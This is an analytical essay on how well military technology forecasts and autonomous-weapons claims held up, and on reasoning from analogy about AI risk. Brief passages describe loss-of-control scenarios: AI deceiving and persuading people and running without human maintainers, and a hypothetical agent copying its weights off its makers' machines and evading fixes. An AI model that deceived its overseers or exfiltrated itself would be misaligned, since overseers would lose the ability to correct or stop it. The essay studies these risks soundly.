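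Vague wording is the most obvious defect. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Kott and Perconti dropped the vaguest statements, but their judges still had to guess what some of the others meant. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. If a forecaster had called a technology possible if research went well, the judges read only that it would be available by 2020. Removing the caveats made the statements easier to grade, but it means that nobody can compare the forecasters' confidence with their results.

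Some of the predictions were also easy, and forecasters deserve little credit for predicting that armies will keep doing what they already do. The 81 include "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield", from O'Hanlon's book of 2000, and "UAVs will be used as scouts", from Peters's novel of 1991. Israel had already used UAVs (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones) to scout in Lebanon in 1982.

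A grader can judge how much skill a set of forecasts required by comparing it with a simple rule, such as assuming that recent trends will continue. Neither Albright nor Kott and Perconti made such a comparison. *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), O'Hanlon's review of his own earlier book, makes one possible. In the book, O'Hanlon predicted how fast 29 kinds of technology would advance by 2020. He defined a "moderate" advance as an improvement of up to a couple of tens of percent, a "high" one as perhaps 50 to 100 percent, and a "revolutionary" one as letting armed forces do important things they previously could not even attempt.

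When O'Hanlon graded the book in 2018, he left 19 of the 29 ratings unchanged. All eight of his "high" ratings were wrong, because seven of those technologies had advanced only moderately and robotics had gone through a revolution. According to his revised table, a forecaster who rated every technology "moderate" would have been right 24 times but would have missed all three revolutions, in computer hardware, computer software and robotics. O'Hanlon had predicted the first two.

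Kott has proposed a more sophisticated rule for numerical forecasts. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019), he plots the energy that weapons from longbows to tanks can direct at a target, for a given weight and time. This measure doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and has doubled about every 15 years since. Such a curve might help predict the power of a future gun, but analysts cannot use it to grade yes-or-no statements like the 81 or to anticipate a new kind of weapon.

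Another objection is that the graders had an interest in the result. In 2018 Kott was chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director. Their conclusion that long-term forecasts can guide investment in research suited the interests of a research laboratory. All their judges were Army scientists. The judges rated the forecasts independently, which offers some protection against bias, but Kott and Perconti decided which forecasts to include and how to settle disagreements.

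The Army's most senior scientists and engineers gave about a C to STAR21, a study that the National Research Council completed for the Army in 1992 and that forecast technology about 15 years ahead. Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) asked for the grades for *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*. Lyons was a former director of the Army Research Laboratory. The scientists and engineers judged some topics about right, some too optimistic, some wrong and some missing, in roughly equal shares, and found very few cases in which the study had underestimated progress. Only about a quarter of the verdicts were therefore "about right", or about a third if the omissions, which included the World Wide Web, are left out.

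A different standard can lower measured accuracy even more. Kott and Perconti cite research by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14 percent of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead were successful. Fye's team counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time span before or after the predicted year. For a forecast made in 2000 for 2020, that means between 2014 and 2026. If the technology arrived in 2005, Fye's team would count the forecast as a failure, while Kott and Perconti would count it as a success because they accepted any date up to 2020. The gap between 14 and 76 percent is therefore partly due to different scoring rules.

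### Optimism about new weapons

People who promote weapons programmes have a worse reputation than the forecasters in these studies. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026, *Texas National Security Review*) describes a series of American programmes that delivered far less than their promoters promised. Speaking to Congress in 1966 about a planned defence against ballistic missiles, the secretary of the Army said, "All major engineering problems have been solved." The United States opened one site in 1975 and shut it within months. The Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force, before cancelling it in 2021. The barrels wore out quickly, and ships had too little electrical power for rapid fire.

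A secretary of the Air Force suggested that the airborne laser, a missile-killing weapon on a converted 747, might be as revolutionary as the atomic bomb. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, pointed out that it would need a fleet of 747s circling slowly inside enemy airspace, and the Pentagon mothballed it in 2011. The Army's Future Combat System, a network of light vehicles, drones, sensors and weapons, cost at least $19 billion before it was cancelled.

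Lin names psychological, cultural and organisational causes. Planners underestimate costs and delays because they ignore how similar projects turned out. They accept good news on thin evidence but demand overwhelming proof of bad news. American officers also learn a "can-do" attitude that helps in battle but makes doubts about engineering sound like defeatism. Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary under Ronald Reagan, called a national missile shield "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions". Because programmes compete for the same budget, a manager who is candid about problems may lose funding to a less candid one. Lin notes that outsiders usually cannot tell whether the less candid manager is lying or has come to believe the sales pitch.

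Lin adopts Amara's Law, the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Early forecasts tend to focus on direct uses, some of which fail. Later, engineers fix the faults and people find indirect uses that were hard to foresee. Electricity made radio and radar possible, though it never became an important way to electrocute enemy troops. Many people doubted the satellite navigation system GPS in the 1970s, and a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms in 1991, but American forces now worry that they depend on the system too much.

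These cases show that the pattern occurs but not how often. Lin chose them to illustrate an argument, and he does not count the programmes that worked as promised. Amara's Law is also hard to refute unless somebody says how long the short run is, because an enthusiast can always claim that a failed technology's long run has not begun. Albright's results count partly against the law, because most of Kahn and Wiener's predictions outside computing still looked too optimistic after 33 years, a long run by most standards.

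Lin's account and Kott and Perconti's high marks can both be right, because a forecaster can correctly predict that a weapon will exist and still be wrong about whether it will matter. Russia has fired hypersonic missiles in Ukraine, so a forecast that some country would have them would score full marks under Kott and Perconti's rules. Lin counts the same missiles as a disappointment because Ukraine has shot many of them down and the rest have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles. Kott also accepts that the military overreaches, and says the Army should have known in the 1990s that the technology for the Future Combat System was decades away.

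Lin applies the same caution to AI, which he thinks should be judged case by case. He credits it with better missile warning from satellites. But he also cites a program for spotting missiles in images that had learned from one missile seen at an angle. When tested on several missiles seen from nearly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time and reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. That test was reported in 2021, so it is weak evidence of what AI could do in 2026.

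### From average accuracy to extreme events

Although 76 percent of the old forecasts came true, it would be a mistake to give a loss-of-control scenario a 76 percent chance. The forecasters Kott and Perconti studied mostly described technologies they expected to see, whereas analysts often study a catastrophe because it would be terrible, even if they think it unlikely. None of the 81 statements was about an accident or a disaster, so the forecasters' accuracy on such events is unknown.

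A forecaster can also have a high average accuracy and still miss every rare event. Always answering "moderate" would have scored 83 percent to O'Hanlon's 66, but would have missed every revolution. A government that ranked advisers by average accuracy would prefer that rule, although O'Hanlon's forecasts would have been more useful for avoiding surprise. Similarly, someone who predicts every January that AI will cause no catastrophe that year will have a perfect record until the first catastrophe happens.

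The record is more useful for judging the separate steps of a scenario. For example, two of RAND's four requirements for extinction are persuading and deceiving people, which depends mostly on software, and running without human maintainers, which depends on robots and other hardware. If the old pattern holds, forecasts about the software deserve more trust than forecasts about the robots. But those forecasts may have worked because computing improved steadily, and a sudden jump in ability would break that trend.

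Even a correct forecast of a technology may not reveal the danger it brings. O'Hanlon predicted the revolution in computers but did not adequately foresee how vulnerable to cyberattack armed forces would become by relying on computers. He now thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period. He says such misses happen partly because it is hard to predict how technologies will combine and how military organisations will respond to them, and loss of control would depend on both.

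## How autonomous weapons were judged when first proposed

Engineers, officers, lawyers and campaigners have made claims about autonomous weapons for more than forty years, long enough to check some of them. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if it picks its own targets once activated. Many of the claims rest on other definitions, and which ones came true depends partly on the definition used.

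### DARPA's plan and its critics

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, was taking autonomous weapons seriously by 1983. That year it published a plan, *Strategic Computing*, to spend about $600 million over five years on military AI. *Strategic Computing* said the United States might launch "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on distant reconnaissance and attack missions in place of simple guided missiles. DARPA set no date for these vehicles but expected the underlying technology to emerge over the following decade.

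DARPA's case for smarter machines began with a radar failure in a recent war. One side had a computerised radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side owned the same radar and found a way to fool it. Four aircraft approached together, then split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was simple, but writing and testing it at home and flying it to the front took several days. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt on the spot. It expected defence against nuclear missiles to leave so little time that commanders would have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

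The first test used an unarmed, eight-wheeled truck called the Autonomous Land Vehicle. DARPA's planners estimated that such a vehicle would need a vision system running 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times what the most powerful conventional computers of 1983 could manage. They wanted it to drive at 80 kilometres an hour on roads by 1990. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives the results. The vehicle averaged 3 kilometres an hour in 1985, against a target of 10, and reached 20 in 1987. The engineers then concentrated on cross-country driving, choosing routes without obstacles too small for the vehicle to detect. On these routes it managed 3.5 to 5 kilometres an hour, close to that year's goal, and finished about three-quarters of its runs. The programme ended in 1989.

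A different system passed 80 kilometres an hour in 1991, a year after DARPA's deadline. It used a neural network that learned to steer by watching a person drive. Engineers had to tune the earlier vehicle's road-following software by hand for different roads. DARPA's planners were therefore nearly right about the speed and the date, but the success came from a method that mainstream machine-vision researchers had neglected for almost twenty years. An autonomous weapon must also choose targets, which none of these vehicles had to do.

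Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, criticised DARPA's plan in an article reprinted in Computers and People (1985). They objected that DARPA hoped for reliable decision-making "in circumstances where there may simply be no way to ...", whether by computers or people. They accepted that AI was a powerful new technology and did not call autonomous weapons impossible.

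Ornstein and his colleagues took their best evidence from American missile-warning systems, which had regularly reported attacks that were not happening. The causes included a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip and an operator who loaded a training tape onto the wrong drive. Each time, people had enough time and common sense to work out what was wrong. They argued that programmers could not write common sense down as rules, because nobody knows in advance which piece of everyday knowledge a situation will require. For example, someone giving a friend directions to a house does not list every fallen tree or flat tire the friend might have to deal with on the way.

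They also quoted an exchange from a Senate hearing in April 1984. Officials had acknowledged that a computer might have to decide to fire a space laser meant to hit Soviet missiles just after launch. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president. When Senator Joe Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake, DARPA's director replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake."

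The false alarms show that letting a computer start a nuclear war is dangerous, but they are weaker evidence against a weapon whose mistakes would sink one ship. The argument about common sense was made against expert systems, programs that apply rules written by hand. It was right about those, but later AI systems learn from data, so the argument needs to be made again for them.

### Noel Sharkey's warnings

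By 2006 journalists were reporting military plans for armed robots as news. Future Intelligence's *Robot warriors take over the battlefield* (2006) describes an American plan for completely autonomous robot soldiers by 2035 and quotes a general who said unmanned vehicles were making films like *Star Wars* real.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, became the best-known critic of such plans. In the Guardian article *Robot wars are a reality* (2007), he warned that people were "sleepwalking into a brave new world" in which machines would choose their own victims. He expected falling prices to set off an arms race that would be hard to stop, and he called the machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". In *The grim reality of robots at war* (2008), he asked for international legislation "before it is too late".

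Sharkey thought autonomous weapons were easy to build. Times Higher Education reported that, in a speech in London in February 2008, he said cheap robot parts meant it "wouldn't require a lot of skill" and that terrorists might use such weapons. He thought it infeasible to make them obey the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. Scientific American reported that he complained computers could not even pick a cow out of a barnyard scene. *Call for debate on killer robots* (Palmer, 2009) reports that he put reliable recognition of friend and foe at least 50 years away. He proposed a ban until the weapons could comply with the law.

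Software can now find the cow, so Sharkey's example has dated badly. His wider point has not, because the number of mistakes a weapon makes depends on where it is used as well as on how well it sees. Suppose that one person in 20 in a town is a fighter, and that a weapon recognises 95 percent of the fighters but also mistakes 5 percent of the civilians for fighters. The shares of the population it would attack are

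fighters: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
civilians: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

so half of its victims would be civilians. In an empty desert, the same weapon would kill no civilians at all.

The press did not always take Sharkey seriously. He was also a judge on the television contest *Robot Wars*, and The Register's *AI prof* (2008) answered his warning about terrorists with "Flee, oh flee for your lives while you still can!" Sharkey said in Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) that the armed forces were the ones who got their view of AI from science fiction.

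At least one weapon that fitted Sharkey's description was already on sale. Israel's Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft from the 1990s, circles over an area, searches for radar transmissions and dives into the source. Soldiers launch it without knowing exactly which radar it will hit. Sharkey described it to BBC News in 2009 as a fully autonomous weapon that needs no human intervention. But recognising a radar signal is much easier than recognising a civilian, so the Harpy did not disprove his claim about telling friend from foe.

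### Doctrine, campaigners and lawyers, 2011 to 2013

In March 2011 the British Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. It reserved the word "autonomous" for a machine "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and of grasping its situation as a human would, and classed less capable machines as automated. By this standard no autonomous weapon existed, and the Harpy was not close to being one. The note also said that Britain had no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons.

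People who think militaries will not want autonomous weapons can point to statements like this British one and to the reasons behind it. Officers want to know what their weapons will do, and they have to answer for mistakes. In 1983, DARPA had recorded a similar worry among commanders about autonomous systems in the hours between peace and war, when the rules for opening fire change quickly. But the British statement is a policy, and nobody can score it as a forecast. A ministry that has no intention of building something today can change its mind if an enemy builds it first.

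On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*. It called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, which some experts thought could be built within 20 to 30 years. The report argued that such weapons would probably be unable to tell civilians from fighters or to judge whether an attack would do too much harm to civilians, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible when they killed the wrong people. It treated automatic defences such as Iron Dome as precursors, not as fully autonomous weapons. Sharkey (2012) wrote "This is not the stuff of science fiction" in *America's mindless killer robots must be stopped*, an article supporting the report.

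Two days after the report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who was then a civilian official, had led the group that drafted it, according to *Don't fear the robopocalypse* (Crowder, 2018). The directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". It did not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Commanders and operators had to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and senior officials had to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Crew-supervised defences, such as a ship's guns against incoming missiles, were exempt from that review. The Pentagon therefore treated autonomous weapons as something it already had and could manage.

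Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law at the US Naval War College, made the legal case for that view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He accused Human Rights Watch of confusing two rules. The first bans any weapon that nobody could ever aim at a military target alone, and the second bans using an otherwise lawful weapon indiscriminately, such as by firing it into a crowd. Schmitt argued that it would be unlawful to use an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians in a city, but that a commander could lawfully send the same weapon against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes.

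Schmitt and Sharkey can both be right about the facts, as the calculations for the town and the desert show. They disagree about what to do with a weapon that is lawful in one place and unlawful in another, which neither the law as it stood in 2013 nor any camera test could settle. Schmitt relies on commanders to keep such a weapon out of cities, but Sharkey doubts that they will, or that a weapon made for the desert will stay there.

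### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film, to coincide with United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In the film, a salesman demonstrates a palm-sized drone that finds a person by face recognition, flies at their head and sets off a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians and students. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says at the end that the film shows what combining and miniaturising existing technology would produce.

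Scharre, who had since moved to a Washington think tank, replied in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (2017). He called the film "very much science fiction" and said that its slick production hid "leaps of logic". He accepted that a small drone with face recognition could in principle hunt for a particular person, and that nobody could keep the components away from terrorists. But he doubted the film's scenario of mass killing, which required four further things to be true.

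For the scenario to happen, governments would have to mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, and Scharre saw no evidence that any planned to. There would have to be no effective defence, but armies and companies were already working on jammers, nets and other ways to stop small drones. Governments would have to let terrorists get large stocks of the drones, although they mostly keep advanced military weapons away from terrorists. And terrorists would have to organise attacks with thousands of drones at once, which is far harder than flying one.

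Russell replied to Scharre in January 2018 with *Why You Should Fear "Slaughterbots"*, written with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, who were also connected to the institute. They argued mainly that an attack with 10,000 drones needs 10,000 pilots if each drone must have one, but only a few people if the drones choose their own targets. They concluded that autonomy by itself creates a potential weapon of mass destruction, whatever its makers intend. They also thought Scharre was too confident about defences and about keeping weapons off the black market. They accepted that a treaty could not stop an amateur from building a single drone, but argued that it could stop arms companies from making millions.

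Scharre ended the exchange in IEEE Spectrum (2018). He found it significant that people could agree about "what is technologically feasible" and still disagree about what would happen, and he thought much of the disagreement concerned politics and how institutions react. Both sides considered the drone plausible, but they disagreed about how likely the steps were that would lead from it to a massacre. Those steps depended more on ministries, smugglers and police than on engineers.

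Governments did later mass-produce small lethal drones. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. They were meant for use against soldiers, and human pilots fly most of them, so Scharre's first doubt has held as he worded it. But in May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had hunted civilians in and around the city of Kherson, killing almost 150, and it called the killings crimes against humanity. Human control did not protect these civilians, even though the operators could see them on a screen, which is a problem for the view that human control is the main safeguard.

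The record on defences is also mixed. Scharre had expected countermeasures like those used in Ukraine, where jammers that cut the radio link between pilot and drone became standard equipment and soldiers hung nets over roads. Engineers then built drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and others that finish the attack by themselves when the link fails. Jamming gave both armies a reason to want more autonomy, a possibility that neither side of the debate had made central to its case.

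In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) acknowledged that in the previous few weeks several non-state groups had launched saturation attacks, which send enough drones at once to overwhelm a defence. In January 2018, for example, 13 homemade drones attacked Russian bases in Syria, though Russia said it had stopped them all. No known attack has come near the scale of those in the film *Slaughterbots*.

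### Libya and Ukraine

Many people date the first use of an autonomous weapon against humans to Libya in 2020. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Tripoli government forces had used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems", including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against retreating enemy troops. The panel wrote that these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

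The headlines that followed claimed more than the evidence supports. The evidence from Libya shows that an army had a weapon that may have been able to attack people autonomously, but not that the weapon did so. The panel did not describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, or say that the drone had killed anybody. The Kargu-2 can also fly under an operator's control, and wreckage does not reveal which mode was in use. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and it had also advertised the drone's autonomous functions.

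The evidence is much better for a more limited kind of autonomy used in Ukraine. A pilot typically flies a drone to within a few hundred metres of a vehicle and marks it on the screen. If jamming then breaks the link, software on the drone tracks the vehicle and steers the drone the rest of the way. In a March 2025 CSIS study, Kateryna Bondar reported that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At the low end of both ranges, an army would need ten drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it. Bondar also found that full autonomy was still absent from the battlefield, because people continued to choose the targets.

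Claims from 2026 go further but are less precise. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said in November 2026 that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", was in use on the battlefield. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, writes that governments in favour of a treaty pointed to AI-powered weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Both descriptions would fit software that only suggests targets to an officer. They strongly suggest that armies are interested in AI for targeting, but they do not show that any weapon chose a person to kill without human approval.

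### A new command and an unfinished treaty

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) describes its purpose as advancing autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a start date of 1 October 2027 for the command. Creating a new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

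The command's approved mission includes building affordable "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap machines. Remotely piloted drones can do that, so the mission leaves it less clear than the command's name suggests whether the world's most powerful military has decided it wants autonomous weapons. The command is good evidence against the idea that armed forces will cling to crewed tanks and aircraft, but weaker evidence that they want to let machines choose targets.

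Governments had meanwhile spent 13 years discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, in Geneva, they decided that a group of experts should draw up an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covered the weapons. As Løvold recounts, Russia also refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the final text says "elaborate" instead.

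Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a significant step forward. Tegmark, one of Scharre's opponents in 2018, called it an "empty agreement". The outcome is not the legislation that Sharkey asked for in 2007, and it does not test Russell and his colleagues' claim that a treaty could prevent mass production. Schmitt's position also remains in dispute, since most participating governments said the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

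### Claims and outcomes

The table gives the main claims with their outcomes as of December 2026.

| Claim | Author | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle will drive itself at 80 km/h on roads by 1990 | DARPA | 1983 | Failed narrowly. Another system did it in 1991. |
| Completely autonomous vehicles could carry out distant attack missions | DARPA | 1983 | Partly held, late. Some weapons find certain targets alone, but people plan the missions. |
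| Reliable automated decisions may be unattainable in critical military situations | Ornstein, Smith and Suchman | 1985 | Held for expert systems. Open for later AI. |
| Completely autonomous robot soldiers by 2035 | US plan, reported by Future Intelligence | 2006 | Not yet due. |
| Cheap technology may soon start a robot arms race | Sharkey | 2007 | Held for drones. Unclear for weapons that choose targets. |
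| Reliable recognition of friend and foe is at least 50 years away | Sharkey | 2009 | Cannot be scored as true before 2059. |
| Fully autonomous weapons could exist within 20 to 30 years | Experts cited by Human Rights Watch | 2012 | Due between 2032 and 2042. Already true on the Pentagon's definition. |
| Some uses of autonomous weapons are lawful under existing law | Schmitt | 2013 | A legal argument, not a forecast. Governments disagree on whether existing law is enough. |
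| No sign that governments will mass-produce small drones to kill civilians on a large scale | Scharre | 2017 | Held so far, though governments make millions of small drones for war. |
| Defences against small drones will work | Scharre | 2017 | Partly held. Jamming works until engineers find a way around it. |
| A few people could use autonomous drones for mass killing | Russell and colleagues | 2018 | Has not happened. Still possible. |

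DARPA's claim about road speed is the only one here that anyone can score without dispute, because it came with a number, a date and a test. Most of the others lack at least one of these. "Soon" in Sharkey's warning could mean two years or twenty, and a claim that something "could" happen fails only if someone proves it impossible. Readers also can't use the table to calculate a success rate, because its claims come from prominent people whose words others kept repeating.

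The record only partly supports the popular story that experts dismissed autonomous weapons as science fiction and were then proved wrong. DARPA was funding the technology in 1983, and the Harpy was in service long before Sharkey's first warning. The mockery of 2008 came from a technology website. Scharre called mass killing by terrorists science fiction, and it has not happened, but he accepted that somebody could build the drone. British officials came closest to calling the weapons themselves unreal, mainly through how they defined them.

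### How the definition decides who was right

Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on which official definition one applies. The table compares three of them.

| Weapon | DARPA, 1983 | Britain, 2011 | Pentagon, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, which searches an area and dives on a radar | Probably autonomous | Automated | Autonomous |
| Drone that follows a target its pilot has marked | Probably autonomous | Automated | Semi-autonomous |
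| Machine that understands a commander's aim and chooses targets to achieve it | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

DARPA's broad definition covered devices that can sense their surroundings, plan and act. Its examples included cruise missiles and some "smart" munitions, a few of which DARPA said were already useful. By that definition, some autonomous weapons existed before the research began. The Pentagon's later definition depends only on whether a person or the machine selects the target. It includes both a decades-old anti-radar weapon and an imaginary robot soldier, but excludes most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine.

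The British definition of an autonomous weapon is so strict that a weapon could search a city for people to kill and still count as merely automated. CNAS (2015) reports that at UN talks that year, some participants argued that existing systems already qualified as autonomous, while Britain maintained that autonomous weapons "do not and may never" exist. Both claims were correct under the definitions their speakers used. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the British definition was clearly out of step with those of most other governments.

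Campaigners have also moved between definitions. In 2012 they described a ban as pre-emptive, which requires a narrow definition that excludes the Harpy and Iron Dome. When they say that autonomous weapons are already on the battlefield, they need a broader one. A campaigner can therefore claim to have foreseen the weapons' arrival, while a sceptic can point to an operator's role in using the same drone in Libya or Ukraine and say that they have still not arrived. Any sceptic can cite Scharre, who told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that "at some level a human is always involved". He added that what changes is where the human is involved. Asking where the human is involved seems more useful than asking whether a weapon is autonomous. An investigator can find out who chose the area and the target, how long before the strike they did so, and whether anybody could still have called it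 off.

The experts who meet in Geneva in 2027 will also have to choose a definition. UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. If the experts adopt that wording, the new rules will apply to anti-radar weapons that several armies have owned for decades, and governments will have to exempt or restrict them. If they adopt wording like Britain's from 2011, every government could sign at once, because nobody owns a weapon it would cover.

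## Arguing from analogy

People who worry about losing control of AI often point out that autonomous weapons once sounded to many like science fiction, and that the Pentagon now has a directive on them. This is an argument from analogy. It lists features that a new case shares with a known one and concludes that something else true of the known case is probably true of the new one.

In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and spread much faster than he had intended. It infected roughly 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Administrators got rid of it within days because it used the same few tricks everywhere, so one set of fixes worked on every machine. An AI agent that copied its weights to outside machines would also be software spreading beyond its makers' control, but it might change its methods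 once it detected the fixes. If it did, administrators might not be able to remove it as quickly, even though the two cases look alike.

An analogy is strong when the shared features are the ones that cause the outcome. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), in *From metaphor to analogy in science*, describe how scientific standards for analogies changed. Alchemists connected gold with the sun partly because both are yellow. The engineer Sadi Carnot compared the heat in a steam engine with falling water. His comparison helped explain the engine because in both cases the power depends on how much flows and how far it drops.

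### How officials use precedents

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how American officials decided to fight in Vietnam. The precedents that mattered most were the Korean War, the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, and the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Khong argues that these precedents helped officials make decisions, and were not cited only to sell decisions already made. Officials used them to define the situation, judge the stakes and find a response, and then to decide whether that response would work, whether it was right and what dangers it carried.

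Comparing Vietnam to Korea made sending troops look both right and likely to succeed, because American troops had saved a non-communist south from attack by a communist north. The comparison also gave a reason to escalate slowly, since China had entered the Korean War as American forces neared its border. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected in 1964 that South Vietnam had a weak government and faced a guerrilla war, whereas South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion.

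Two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, proposed a remedy in their book *Thinking in Time* (1986). *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises their method. Officials first list what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation. When somebody brings up a precedent, they list its similarities to the present and its differences from it. May advised them to keep talking until they had found at least three of each. He and Neustadt admired how John F. Kennedy's advisers handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The advisers compared an American air strike on Cuba with Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy not to order the strike. They dropped less useful comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade.

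Officials used analogy less well in the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier in New Jersey died of a flu that seemed related to the 1918 strain, the government set out to vaccinate the whole country. According to Shortform's *Thinking in Time Summary*, officials relied too heavily on the 1918 pandemic and neglected crucial differences. Doctors in 1918 had no antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many flu patients, and the 1976 virus had not spread beyond one army base. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, the pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some recipients developed a paralysing illness. Before the government decided, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, had asked his colleagues what new evidence would change their minds. Neustadt and May made "Alexander's question" part of their method.

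Listing differences does not guarantee a good decision either. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, compared France's war in Vietnam with America's and concluded that they were very different, partly because the French public had turned against its war while Americans supported theirs. That difference was real when he wrote, but within three years much of the American support had gone.

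### Warnings that came true and warnings that did not

People often support a new warning by listing old ones that experts wrongly dismissed, but such a list leaves out the warnings they rightly dismissed. Suppose somebody collected 500 warnings about new dangers and recorded how experts reacted and what happened next. The counts below are invented.

| Experts' reaction | Came true | Did not come true | Share that came true |
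|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed it | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| Took it seriously | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Of the 400 warnings that experts dismissed, 20 came true and 380 did not. A reader who learns that experts dismissed a warning should therefore lower its probability from 16 percent, the share of all 500 warnings that came true, to 5 percent. An advocate could write a memorable book about the 20, but it would show only that experts sometimes dismiss a warning that comes true. The book would be the same if only 20 of the dismissed warnings had failed, in which case half would have come true and a dismissal would be very weak evidence against a warning. A sceptic's book about the 380 failures would have the same defect, because it would leave out the dismissed warnings that came true.

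Real tables of this kind are hard to fill in because dangers that people prevented end up in the same column as dangers that never existed. For example, programmers spent years before 2000 repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and little went wrong on 1 January. Nobody can say exactly how much would have gone wrong without the repairs.

### Four old warnings

In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Danger!", published in The Strand Magazine in July 1914, a small country called Norland sends eight submarines to sink merchant ships bound for Britain, and hunger forces Britain to give in within weeks. The magazine also printed replies from naval experts, seven of them British admirals, according to University of Minnesota Libraries' *Conan Doyle on the Eve of World War One* (2014). The BBC's *Arthur Conan Doyle's eerie vision of the future of war* quotes several of the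 replies. Admiral Penrose Fitzgerald did not think that "any civilized nation will torpedo unarmed and defenceless merchant ships", and Admiral William Henderson did not believe that an enemy would sink neutral ships.

Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning the following February, and between February and April 1917 its submarines sank more than 1.8 million tons of shipping. Fitzgerald and Henderson had misjudged what an enemy would be willing to do with submarines, rather than the submarines' capabilities. At least one expert took the story seriously. The BBC quotes the naval writer Arnold White, who thought Conan Doyle had found the weakest point of the British Empire, although *Great Britain and the Next War*, a web page about Conan Doyle's military writing, says that all the experts scorned the story.

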